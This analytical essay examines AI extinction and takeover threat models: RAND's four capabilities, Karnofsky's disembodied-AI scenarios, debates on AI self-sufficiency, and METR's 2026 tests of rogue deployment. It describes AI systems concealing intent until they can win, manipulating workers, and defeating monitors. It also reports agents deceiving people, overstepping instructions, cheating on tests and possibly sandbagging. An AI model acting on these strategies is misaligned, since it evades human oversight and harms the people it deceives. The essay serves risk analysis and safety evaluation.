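Any attacker needs some way to affect the physical world, but an AI system might not have to seize control of anything. The MIRI essay argues that people will hand over important systems willingly. Its example is two investment firms with equally good AI. One firm's staff study every recommendation before acting on it, while the other firm follows its AI blindly, trades far more often and makes much more money. Similarly, once a hospital saves twice as many patients with AI, removing the AI would mean letting patients die.

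These pressures are real, but they are stronger in trading and medicine than in nuclear weapons, since a government gives up little profit by keeping AI away from its launch systems. The essay therefore gives good reasons to expect AI to run much of the economy, but weaker reasons to expect it to control the systems that RAND's scenarios require.

How much an AI system would need to persuade people depends on its other resources. With enough capable robots, it might not need human help. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that persuasion would not always work and that each attempt would risk detection. Defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to authorise a dangerous action. Mueller made a similar point about recruits to a nuclear plot.

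Concealment matters only while people could still stop the attack. The MIRI essay argues that they probably could not agree to do so. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and people voluntarily dimmed their lights instead. People would accept much more disruption to save their lives than to honour an inventor, but only if they believed they were in danger. An AI system could therefore do without perfect secrecy if the evidence against it stayed ambiguous.

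The team thought AI would have to keep running without humans because killing the last isolated communities would take further action after society had collapsed. By then, the power stations and data centres that AI depends on would probably have stopped working. But greenhouse gases would go on heating the planet even if the AI that released them had shut down. According to The Sociable, the report's minimum requirements for that scenario are the objective of causing extinction, the ability to organise large-scale manufacturing, and concealment. An attacker that did not care about its own survival would not need the fourth capability, the ability to keep running without humans.

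The claim that all four capabilities are necessary is therefore most convincing for an AI system that acts alone and in secret to spread a disease. A person with an AI tool, or an AI system that people already trust, could lack one of these capabilities and still be dangerous.

### Acting without a body

According to the report, an AI system would need either human helpers or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. Many people find AI takeover hard to believe for this reason. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, answered them by comparing AI systems without bodies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. Karnofsky thinks we should worry about such people, and about AI systems without bodies for the same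 reason.

Karnofsky imagines AI systems earning money from research and trading, hiring or deceiving people, and operating robots and military equipment remotely. Human allies could rent servers and buy property for them, and the authorities might struggle to recognise the threat because the property would legally belong to humans. The systems would not need superhuman intelligence. Using an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be more than a thousand times as many workers as Google employed, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

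Karnofsky is right that an AI system would not need a body of its own to be a threat. Assuming it would need one repeats the mistake the French made at Dien Bien Phu, when they treated lorries as essential for moving guns. But the system would still need people to do physical work for it, and Karnofsky's argument does not show that it could get enough of them for something as large as RAND's scenarios. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems are hostile and cooperate with one another.

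A sceptic of takeover scenarios replied that accounts like this one greatly underestimate practical difficulties. Adding researchers does not reliably speed up science. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress has not obviously accelerated. New technology also requires factories, materials, experiments and skills learned by doing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. The sceptic also argued that leaders such as Napoleon won loyalty partly through personal presence, which an AI system would lack. It could hire a human figurehead, but would then depend on that person. Governments could also freeze its money.

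The point about loyalty seems the weakest, because people often work for employers they have never met. The point about time is much stronger, at least for weapons that nobody has built yet. It suggests a takeover would take years longer than many scenarios assume. But those years would help defenders only if they recognised what was happening. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, hostile AI systems mostly behave well until they have a real chance of winning, so their preparations could look like normal business to outsiders.

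### Taking control first

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the team had analysed the wrong first step, because people who take power rarely do it by killing everybody. Instead, they show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and the country then surrendered.

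Once an AI system was in control, it could use any method to cause extinction and take as long as it needed. It would no longer have to hide from the authorities or finish before the power failed. Most of the difficulties that Vermeer's team identified arise because people are free to resist, so many of them would disappear if people lost control.

But the Rotterdam figure makes taking control look easier than it is. German troops had invaded the Netherlands four days before the bombing and were already fighting in Rotterdam. The bombing persuaded the Dutch to stop resisting an army that could occupy the country. An AI system that frightened a government into surrendering would still need people or machines to enforce its orders.

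A commenter on the Observatory's post objected that it had changed the question, because Vermeer's team deliberately restricted the study to techniques for causing extinction, and losing control of AI does not make nuclear weapons any more lethal. The objection has some merit, since loss of control would be a disaster whether or not extinction followed, and it has different prerequisites. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects separate benchmarks for the likelihood of human extinction and of AI capturing humanity's available resources.

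But a takeover that ends in extinction is still a case of AI causing extinction, so the Observatory's reply does bear on RAND's hypothesis. It replaces the difficulty of killing everyone with the difficulty of taking power, which is much harder to quantify. The Observatory concedes that its account is speculative and that calculation "would do little to either prove or disprove such a scenario". The new ruler would still need a reason to let humanity die out.

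Israeli analysts in 1973 listed what Egypt needed for a larger war than the one Sadat intended. Vermeer's team stated openly that they were considering only extinction, but a reader who used their four capabilities to dismiss a loss of control would make a similar error. RAND has studied that danger separately. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer co-wrote the report.

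### The four capabilities as warning signs

The four capabilities could be useful to monitor even if they are not all necessary. An AI system gaining all of them would be much more worrying than one with none, and some are easier to observe than others.

| Capability | What defenders could watch | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | How a system behaves in tests | It may behave differently when nobody is testing it, or the objective may be a human user's |
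| Physical control | AI access to factories, laboratories and weapons | Access grows for ordinary commercial reasons |
| Persuasion and concealment | Experiments on whether a system can deceive people | A system that conceals well may also conceal this ability |
| Running without people | Automation of power supply, repairs and manufacturing | Some routes to extinction do not require it |

Physical control and the ability to run without people are easiest to see, because both need a lot of equipment. They are also useful to businesses, so their growth would be little evidence of anyone's intentions. A defender who waited for proof of a hostile objective might find that the AI system already had the other three capabilities, leaving very little warning. Vermeer thinks someone could create an AI system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He notes that developers are already trying to make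 AI more autonomous and have observed a capacity for scheming and deception.

Warning also helps only if the defender can act in time. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined emergency measures against a rogue system that had spread around the world. These included shutting down the global internet, setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, and using specialised AI tools against the rogue system. The first two would do enormous damage even if the alarm was false, so a government would want far stronger evidence before using them than before ordering an inspection.

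### Technologies that do not exist yet

The Observatory also objected that the team gave no reason why a future AI system would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. A superintelligence might invent something else. Stark made a related mistake in 1941 when he judged what Japan's torpedoes could do by what American ones had done.

A study of three known technologies can show that a danger exists if one of them is sufficient, but it cannot rule the danger out, because the attacker might use a fourth. The conclusion that there are too few warheads does not apply to other technologies, but some of the team's reasoning does. People would still be numerous and scattered, and would still try to get away, so a new weapon would also have to reach isolated communities.

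Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for limits that would hold even against a superintelligence. They imagine two people exchanging a secret message while an AI adversary tries to read it. As the adversary becomes more capable, and eventually discovers new physics, the two move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger codes. Their last defence is a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. No amount of intelligence or computing power can break this code, because every possible message of that length is equally consistent with the coded text.

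This is a much better barrier than an attacker's current lack of equipment, because no future invention would remove it. But it protects only the message, so the AI system could still steal the key or deceive someone who holds it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope that layers of protection would slow the attacker down and make it easier to detect, but they do not claim that perfect defence is possible.

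Nobody has identified a comparable limit that would prevent an AI system from finding a new way to kill people, so RAND's three verdicts may be incomplete. But this isn't much evidence that such a method exists. As the sceptic of takeover scenarios pointed out, even a superintelligence would probably have to build and test an invention before relying on it.

### What follows from "not ruled out"

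The study neither proved its hypothesis nor clearly refuted it. On its own, a failure to prove that something is impossible is very little evidence of how likely it is. In September 2026, according to Axios, AI researchers publicly acknowledged a "non-zero" chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. Someone who accepted all of RAND's findings could agree with the researchers, and so could someone who thought the chance was one in a billion.

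The study is more useful for deciding on precautions. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would also help against human attackers, so they may be worth doing even if AI never becomes an extinction threat.

Stopping AI development is much more controversial. Vermeer opposes it and argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI. That is too strong, since someone could value the benefits highly and still think the risk outweighs them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report from the same month as RAND's, argues that the default course of AI development has "an unacceptably high likelihood" of leading to extinction, and calls for building the ability to halt dangerous work.

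Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-year halt would permanently remove the danger of extinction but delay medical advances, causing ten million deaths. The halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of extinction was above about one in 820, or 0.12 per cent, counting only the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today. That threshold would be higher if the halt only postponed the danger, and lower if future generations counted too.

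Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, a range that spans this threshold. His team's finding that extinction would be very hard but possible is compatible with almost all of that range, so it cannot justify either his opposition to a shutdown or MIRI's call for a halt.

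## Could AI systems keep running without people?

One of the four capabilities RAND identified is the ability to keep running without human support, which no AI system has today. Chips need electricity, buildings and replacement parts. People mine the materials, run the factories and repair the power lines, so an AI system that killed everyone would apparently destroy itself too.

### From quartz to electricity

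Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes the work that machines would have to take over in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. They would have to:

1. mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors, which comes from specialised mines;
2. turn the quartz into silicon wafers;
3. etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns using light;
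4. construct buildings to house the chips;
5. build power sources and keep them running;
6. repair and eventually replace all this equipment, including the robots that do the work.

Each step has its own supply chain. As Cotra said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, other machines make the machines in a chip factory (a "fab"), and still others make those, all the way down to raw materials.

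If everyone died, some of these steps would matter sooner than others. A power failure would stop most computers at once, but existing chips could keep working for years after the last chip factory closed. Running for a month without people is therefore much easier than running for a century.

Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power supply and robots, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first they could fit more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more hardware. They would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

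Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Her forecast covers what companies build as well as what AI can do. If AI could run a power station but people still did the job, the AI would not be self-sufficient. She doubts that this gap would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would make money by closing it.

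In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything at all in a sector without people. By her account, no major sector has reached it. Tractors and combine harvesters have raised yields enormously, but if nobody could do farm work, output would fall to zero. The share of an industry's work that machines do is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to running without people, since a factory could be 99 per cent automated and still stop within a day.

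People could also easily miss the point at which AI systems first became able to keep running without them. Cotra notes that nobody would hand AI research over to machines that could only just do it, and the same is presumably true of running a power station.

### Lee's case for a much longer wait

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the forecast with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk (*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, 2026). He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never arriving. His median estimate is 50 years.

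Lee has spent years reporting on robots that took longer to arrive than he expected. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots from a company called Starship carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a mix of repair costs, the human labour the robots still need, and thin profits.

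Lee doubts that current humanoid robots are anywhere near good enough, and his first reason is their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks more impressive but is easier for a robot. His second reason is durability. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days.

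Durability matters more for self-sufficiency than for ordinary business, because the robots would have to do the repairs themselves. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours before it breaks down, and repairing it, including making the parts, takes 20 hours of work by other robots. The fleet then spends a fifth of its working time on repairs. If each repair takes more than 100 hours of work, the fleet cannot maintain itself, and building more robots of the same kind doesn't help.

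Lee also thinks that the remaining manual work is spread too thinly for robots to take over easily. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, crawl under a building to connect one, or be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine jams. For most tasks, it is cheaper to buy a simple robot that does nearly all of the job and pay a person to do the rest. Suppose 50 million people do the work that AI depends on, at a million sites, and machines take over 99 per cent of it. The remaining work amounts to only 500,000 full-time jobs, but if every site occasionally needs somebody on the spot, at least a million people have to stay.

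Lee's last reason is tacit knowledge, which also held back the bomb-makers and biologists in earlier sections. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

### Cotra's replies

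Cotra believes that humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because their software is bad, and that their bodies are a smaller problem. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. The hands and motors Lee discusses, by contrast, would improve at the usual pace of engineering.

Cotra described two ways AI systems could acquire tacit knowledge. Companies will train them on the work of fab technicians because it is profitable, and future systems may also be able to learn an unfamiliar job as a person would, by reading the textbooks and improving through trial and error. Lee questioned whether automating a fab would be so profitable, since replacing the staff might save wages without producing more chips. Cotra replied that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer,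 can supply, so there will be great pressure to build and staff more fabs, and Lee agreed that people would try.

Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, pointed out that profit is a less convincing answer for the thousands of obscure components further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to deal with those. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of text. She expects physical skills to follow the same pattern. Much of her forecast therefore depends on general-purpose robots, which do not yet work well. If robots have to learn each trade separately, Lee's scattered 1 per cent could last a long time.

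Her timetable also assumes that AI will help. She told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s AI will probably outperform the best human experts at anything they can do remotely on a computer. Such systems could direct human workers to build robots, and might then control the whole process of making more AI within a year or two. Lee's experience comes from a period when people did nearly all the engineering, so it can't show how much faster such systems would be. But nobody has shown that they would be much faster, and some tests, such as running a motor until it wears out, take a long time however good the engineer is.

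AI systems might also bypass robots. Cotra can imagine highly intelligent AI developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she does not think anyone can put a very low upper limit on the probability. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

### What self-sufficiency is needed for

Someone who says that AI needs people could mean that AI must be self-sufficient to survive human extinction, to seize power, or to do catastrophic harm.

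Cotra accepts the claim about survival, writing in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us". But an army without ships cannot cross the sea, whereas an AI system that needs people might still be able to kill them and then shut down. Its dependence only gives it a reason not to attack, so the argument is partly about intent and holds only if the system values its own survival and understands what it depends on. Israeli analysts made a similar assumption about Hamas, expecting that the destruction an attack would bring on Gaza would deter it.

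Cotra thinks AI systems might plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Human rulers also depend on other people's labour. Coefficient Giving's *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note from a large grant-maker, credits her with the stronger view that self-sufficiency is "a prerequisite for any durable AI takeover". It also argues that an AI system that harms the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. That is a good reason for the system not to wreck the economy, but it could take control without doing so. Conquerors usually want power stations to stay open, and the staff have their own reasons to keep supplying electricity.

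The claim about catastrophic harm is the weakest. A person with an AI tool could start an epidemic while every factory kept running, and an AI system could do enormous damage before its own power failed. Coefficient Giving suggests that a system able to assassinate world leaders or run a biological laboratory by itself might be catastrophic, though far less capable than an army of robots.

The need for power stations and chip factories is a serious objection to the scenario in which an AI system that wants to survive deliberately kills everyone in the near future, but a much weaker objection to the idea that AI could take over at all.

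### People as a substitute for robots

Where robots fall short, an AI system could use human workers. It might hire, deceive or threaten them, or persuade them that its cause was good. Cotra raised the possibility of workers wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces, whom the AI would direct step by step. They would need no special training. Using human workers would largely get around the problem of robot hands. It might also reduce the problem of tacit knowledge, if the AI knew enough to give good instructions.

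Lee agreed that such a society would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he hoped people would not put up with it. Cotra thought it plausible that millions of robots and only thousands of people could sustain a large AI population. Lee thought the work was too scattered for that and put the number of workers needed in the tens of millions.

The number matters because a small group is much easier to recruit and control. Among 8.2 billion people, a cause that attracts one person in a million would have 8,200 followers. Aum Shinrikyo, which was not a mass movement, had about 10,000 members. Recruiting 20 million would mean persuading or coercing one person in 410 across the world, with enough of them in the right mines and power stations. An organisation of that size would need something like the powers of a government. It could not stay secret, and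 its members could go on strike.

A group of 10,000 would also have to take over equipment that other people built and currently guard, and if everyone else died, the group would need food and medicine too. The small number therefore makes more sense for an economy that is already almost completely automated than for today's. But Cotra points out that AI systems could also become self-sufficient by manipulating people into building the automated economy for them. Those people wouldn't have to know what they were helping to do, and many might think they were just doing their jobs.

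### Living on what people leave behind

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) discussed a scenario in which a small team builds an AI system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. One reader responded that much of the disagreement about AI takeover depends on an unstated assumption about logistics. An advanced AI would not need long supply lines if it could invent machines that make whatever they need from local materials. Otherwise, it would have to acquire chips and robots in the ordinary way, and people would have time to notice and respond. The reader was willing to assume that such machines are possible, but expected that developing them would take at least a year of physical experiments.

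Byrnes replied that AI could win without any such invention. It could earn or steal money, break into computers everywhere, and hire, bribe or threaten people into releasing new diseases. The reader objected that the AI would then have no industry to support it, because the power grid would fail within days and rebuilding production from what was left could take centuries.

Byrnes then proposed a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth is dead and one AI system remains. It is as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann and runs on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The grid has failed, but the panel works without it. Solar panels can last thirty years, and chips reportedly last for decades if kept cool and clean. The robots could collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses and data centres, and each new set would run another copy of the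 AI. The AI would eventually have to make chips, but since it would not have to compete on cost, it could use a very slow method that is much simpler than the current one.

The reader had not realised that the AI would be independent of the grid. The reader conceded that such an AI could rebuild the supply chain, though painfully and slowly.

This exchange weakens even the claim about surviving extinction. AI systems might not have to be self-sufficient on the day everyone died, if they could become so before the leftover equipment wore out. Nobody knows well how long either would take. Lee guessed that restarting the fabs could take the rest of humanity decades, which is also about as long as the chips might last. A few robots that had to begin by repairing each other could easily fail to finish in time, although they would have hundreds of millions of chips to use up first.

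The thought experiment also assumes that a single chip can run a system as capable as a human, and that cheap robots have good enough hands to do the work. Byrnes expects AI to need far less computing power in future, but the reader thought the first really powerful systems would need much more than one chip. Lee would probably reject the assumption about robots.

Even after the concession, the reader maintained that slow logistics would make people safer. In the thought experiment, nobody is left to interfere, so the AI can take as long as it needs. Before an attack, however, people might catch the AI during a year spent collecting robots. Whether that delay helps depends on whether the robots look like preparations for an attack or like a successful business.

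### Measuring the dependence

Nobody knows how many people AI systems currently need. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee did not object. Cotra would like a detailed map of the supply chain showing what people and machines do at each step, including basic facts such as how much of the physical work at TSMC is already automated. Researchers could then track the number of people needed as it fell. A takeover that did without most of humanity would be very hard to sustain if AI systems needed tens of millions of people, and much easier if they needed a few thousand.

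Mapping the supply chain would be difficult because it has no clear edge. A fab needs chemicals, the chemical plant needs lorries, and the lorry drivers need food. Stopping at the fab would give far too low a number, but following every link might mean counting most of the economy. What the economy uses now also isn't necessarily essential, as Byrnes's simpler way of making chips suggests.

Coefficient Giving reports that almost nobody is working out what progress in robotics means for the self-sufficiency of AI systems, and it is offering to fund research on the question.

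In the meantime, Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots factories make and how quickly the robots' abilities improve. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair, and Cotra wants a graph of progress in robotic hands. Cotra would count any automation that replaced people in the supply chain, including specialised machines. Lee expects specialised robots to keep needing human helpers, so he would be more impressed by a rapid rise in humanoids that can replace a worker outright.

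Even the number of humanoid robots is uncertain. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 16,000 were produced in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics counted 7,000 sales, excluding consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports three conflicting figures for the first half of 2026.

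| Who counted | What they counted | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | Sales for industry and professional services, 2025 | about 7,000 |
| Denain and Rivière | Production, 2025 | about 16,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipments, first half of 2026 | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Shipments, first half of 2026 | more than 22,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Shipments by Chinese makers, first half of 2026 | more than 30,000 |

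All the counts for 2026 imply rapid growth. Counterpoint's figure is almost four times its figure for the same period of 2025. Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the total, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), so a government tracking this indicator would depend heavily on information from China.

The growth is still weak evidence about who is right, because most of these robots do not do useful work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters (in a report carried by The Straits Times) that research institutions bought many of them, as did companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers were testing single- or double-digit numbers of them per plant. By comparison, factories around the world installed 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024 and had more than 4.6 million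 in operation, according to Finance.ua's *У світі за рік продали лише 7000 людиноподібних роботів*. The shipment counts don't cover cost or repairability, the signs Lee prefers.

Denain and Rivière asked how fast humanoid robot production could grow if robots became able to do most manual tasks and demand jumped at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The current supply of reducers would be enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière thought production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible.

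If the rate reached 8 million and then doubled every year, the total, ignoring robots that wore out, would pass 100 million early in 2034, a little over six years after the jump in demand. Lee allowed ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, so manufacturing may be a smaller obstacle than he thinks. But the calculation assumes a robot that can do the work, and he and Cotra disagree mainly about whether one will exist by then. It also leaves out robots that build robots, which would speed up production.

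Evidence on the quality of robots is mixed. Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. That supports Lee's view that good hands are hard to make cheaply. But Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has used better software to do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Coefficient Giving cites a finding that the largest models for handling objects use only about 1 per cent of the computing power that goes into leading AI models elsewhere, which leaves developers plenty of room to improve these models once they have enough training data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes software from the chip designer NVIDIA that lets physical robots run repeated experiments on their own, and calls it a crude form of self-improvement. These results fit Cotra's view,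 but none of them shows a robot doing a repairman's job for a year.

Coefficient Giving also asks whether people could deliberately make AI systems more reliant on them. For example, a government might require power stations to keep some essential controls that only on-site staff can operate. Like Britain's air defences in 1940, this barrier would need constant upkeep. It would cost money every year, so a country or company that did without the staff could undercut one that kept them. Cotra expects firms to race to automate for this reason.

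## AI agents in 2026: tested limits and later incidents

Nobody can test a self-sufficient AI, because none exists yet. But AI companies already use AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Testers, including outside examiners given access by the company, can run an agent and see how far it gets. The Israeli analysts of 1973 had to infer what Egypt lacked from arms deliveries and a spy's reports. An inability finding is a conclusion from such tests that an AI system cannot do something a threat model requires. It supports step 2 of a feasibility argument, that the actor lacks a prerequisite.

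### METR's tests in early 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the reasoning text those models produce before answering. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four.

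METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). These categories closely match the capability, intent and opportunity that analysts use to assess terrorist threats.

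On means, METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reports that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. On motive, agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

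The evidence on opportunity was mixed. Real monitoring systems had caught many harmful acts, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic posing as a hostile model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. The most advanced models had to do their hard thinking in text that a monitor can read, so METR judged that they would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

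METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR considered it plausible that AI agents could start a rogue deployment. It ruled out only the deployment's survival against people trying to end it. The agents lacked skill, but METR expected them to gain it soon, forecasting that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would "increase substantially in the coming months".

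METR also disclosed that any company could have left unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could redact information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction explicitly only when it thought it mattered a lot to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It said its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such choices. The companies could not veto the public report, though, and METR stands by its conclusions.

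### Why inability is hard to show

A failed test is weaker evidence than a photograph of an empty harbour, because an ability can be present and still not show up.

Elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to show the most it can do, is one source of error. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models in a basic set-up with models in the best set-ups built by outside developers. The better set-ups raised the average success rate on a software benchmark by almost 40 per cent in late 2024, when the gap was largest. Historically, even the newest model in a basic set-up did not match the previous generation in the best one. A tester who used only a basic set-up could therefore report that a new model could not do something an older model was already doing elsewhere. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI can't tell why, and it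 says that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In its report on models released up to October 2025, AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw the model reason about the evaluation and show considerable awareness of its situation. Reasoning about a test does not mean that a model is hiding an ability from the testers, though it would have to reason about the test to do so.

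Testers can look for deliberate underperformance in a model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that another AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR decide that the model was probably not holding back. OpenAI also answered a checklist meant to reveal whether the results were misleading. Both checks are useful, but the first depends on the model writing down what it is really doing, and the second depends on OpenAI answering accurately.

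A clean result can be ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that deep access to a company's internal systems could settle the question, but that a test shortly before release cannot.

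### Measuring how long a task an agent can do

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled human would take. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Estimating a model's time horizon works only if the model fails enough of the long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest ones. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The 12-hour estimate is reasonable for tracking progress, but showing that a model cannot do week-long tasks requires knowing the upper end of the range, which is unknown when there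 are too few long tasks.

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the task's rules instead of solving the task. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same basic set-up.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
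| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester discards those four attempts, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The rule therefore determines whether tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or within it.

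How to score an agent that exploits a flaw in a test depends on the threat model. A company deciding whether to let the agent replace engineers should score the attempt as a failure, because the agent has not shown that it can write the software. But finding a flaw and using it against the wishes of the people in charge is closer to what a rogue deployment needs, so a tester worried about that could not simply treat the attempt as a sign of inability.

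METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors, and it concluded from this that the model could not fully automate AI research. That was reasonable, but it meant the finding rested on other evidence instead of the test METR had designed for the purpose.

The tasks also differ from the threat. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon shows almost nothing about how AI will affect the world, partly because the tasks are so artificial. A computer can score all of them, few punish mistakes, and none involves other autonomous agents. These differences could bias a judgement about rogue deployments in either direction. People trying to stop the agents would make a real attempt harder than the tasks, but the agents might make it easier by working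 together.

A 50 per cent success rate may also be the wrong threshold. Someone who uses an agent for accounting wants it to succeed nearly every time, but an attacker may need only one success. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. However, copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way, so their chances are unlikely to be independent. Each failed attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

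### Testing the parts of an ability

Testers often can't safely try a dangerous act in full, so they test parts of it or a simplified version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. Success rates on its tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at the time, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

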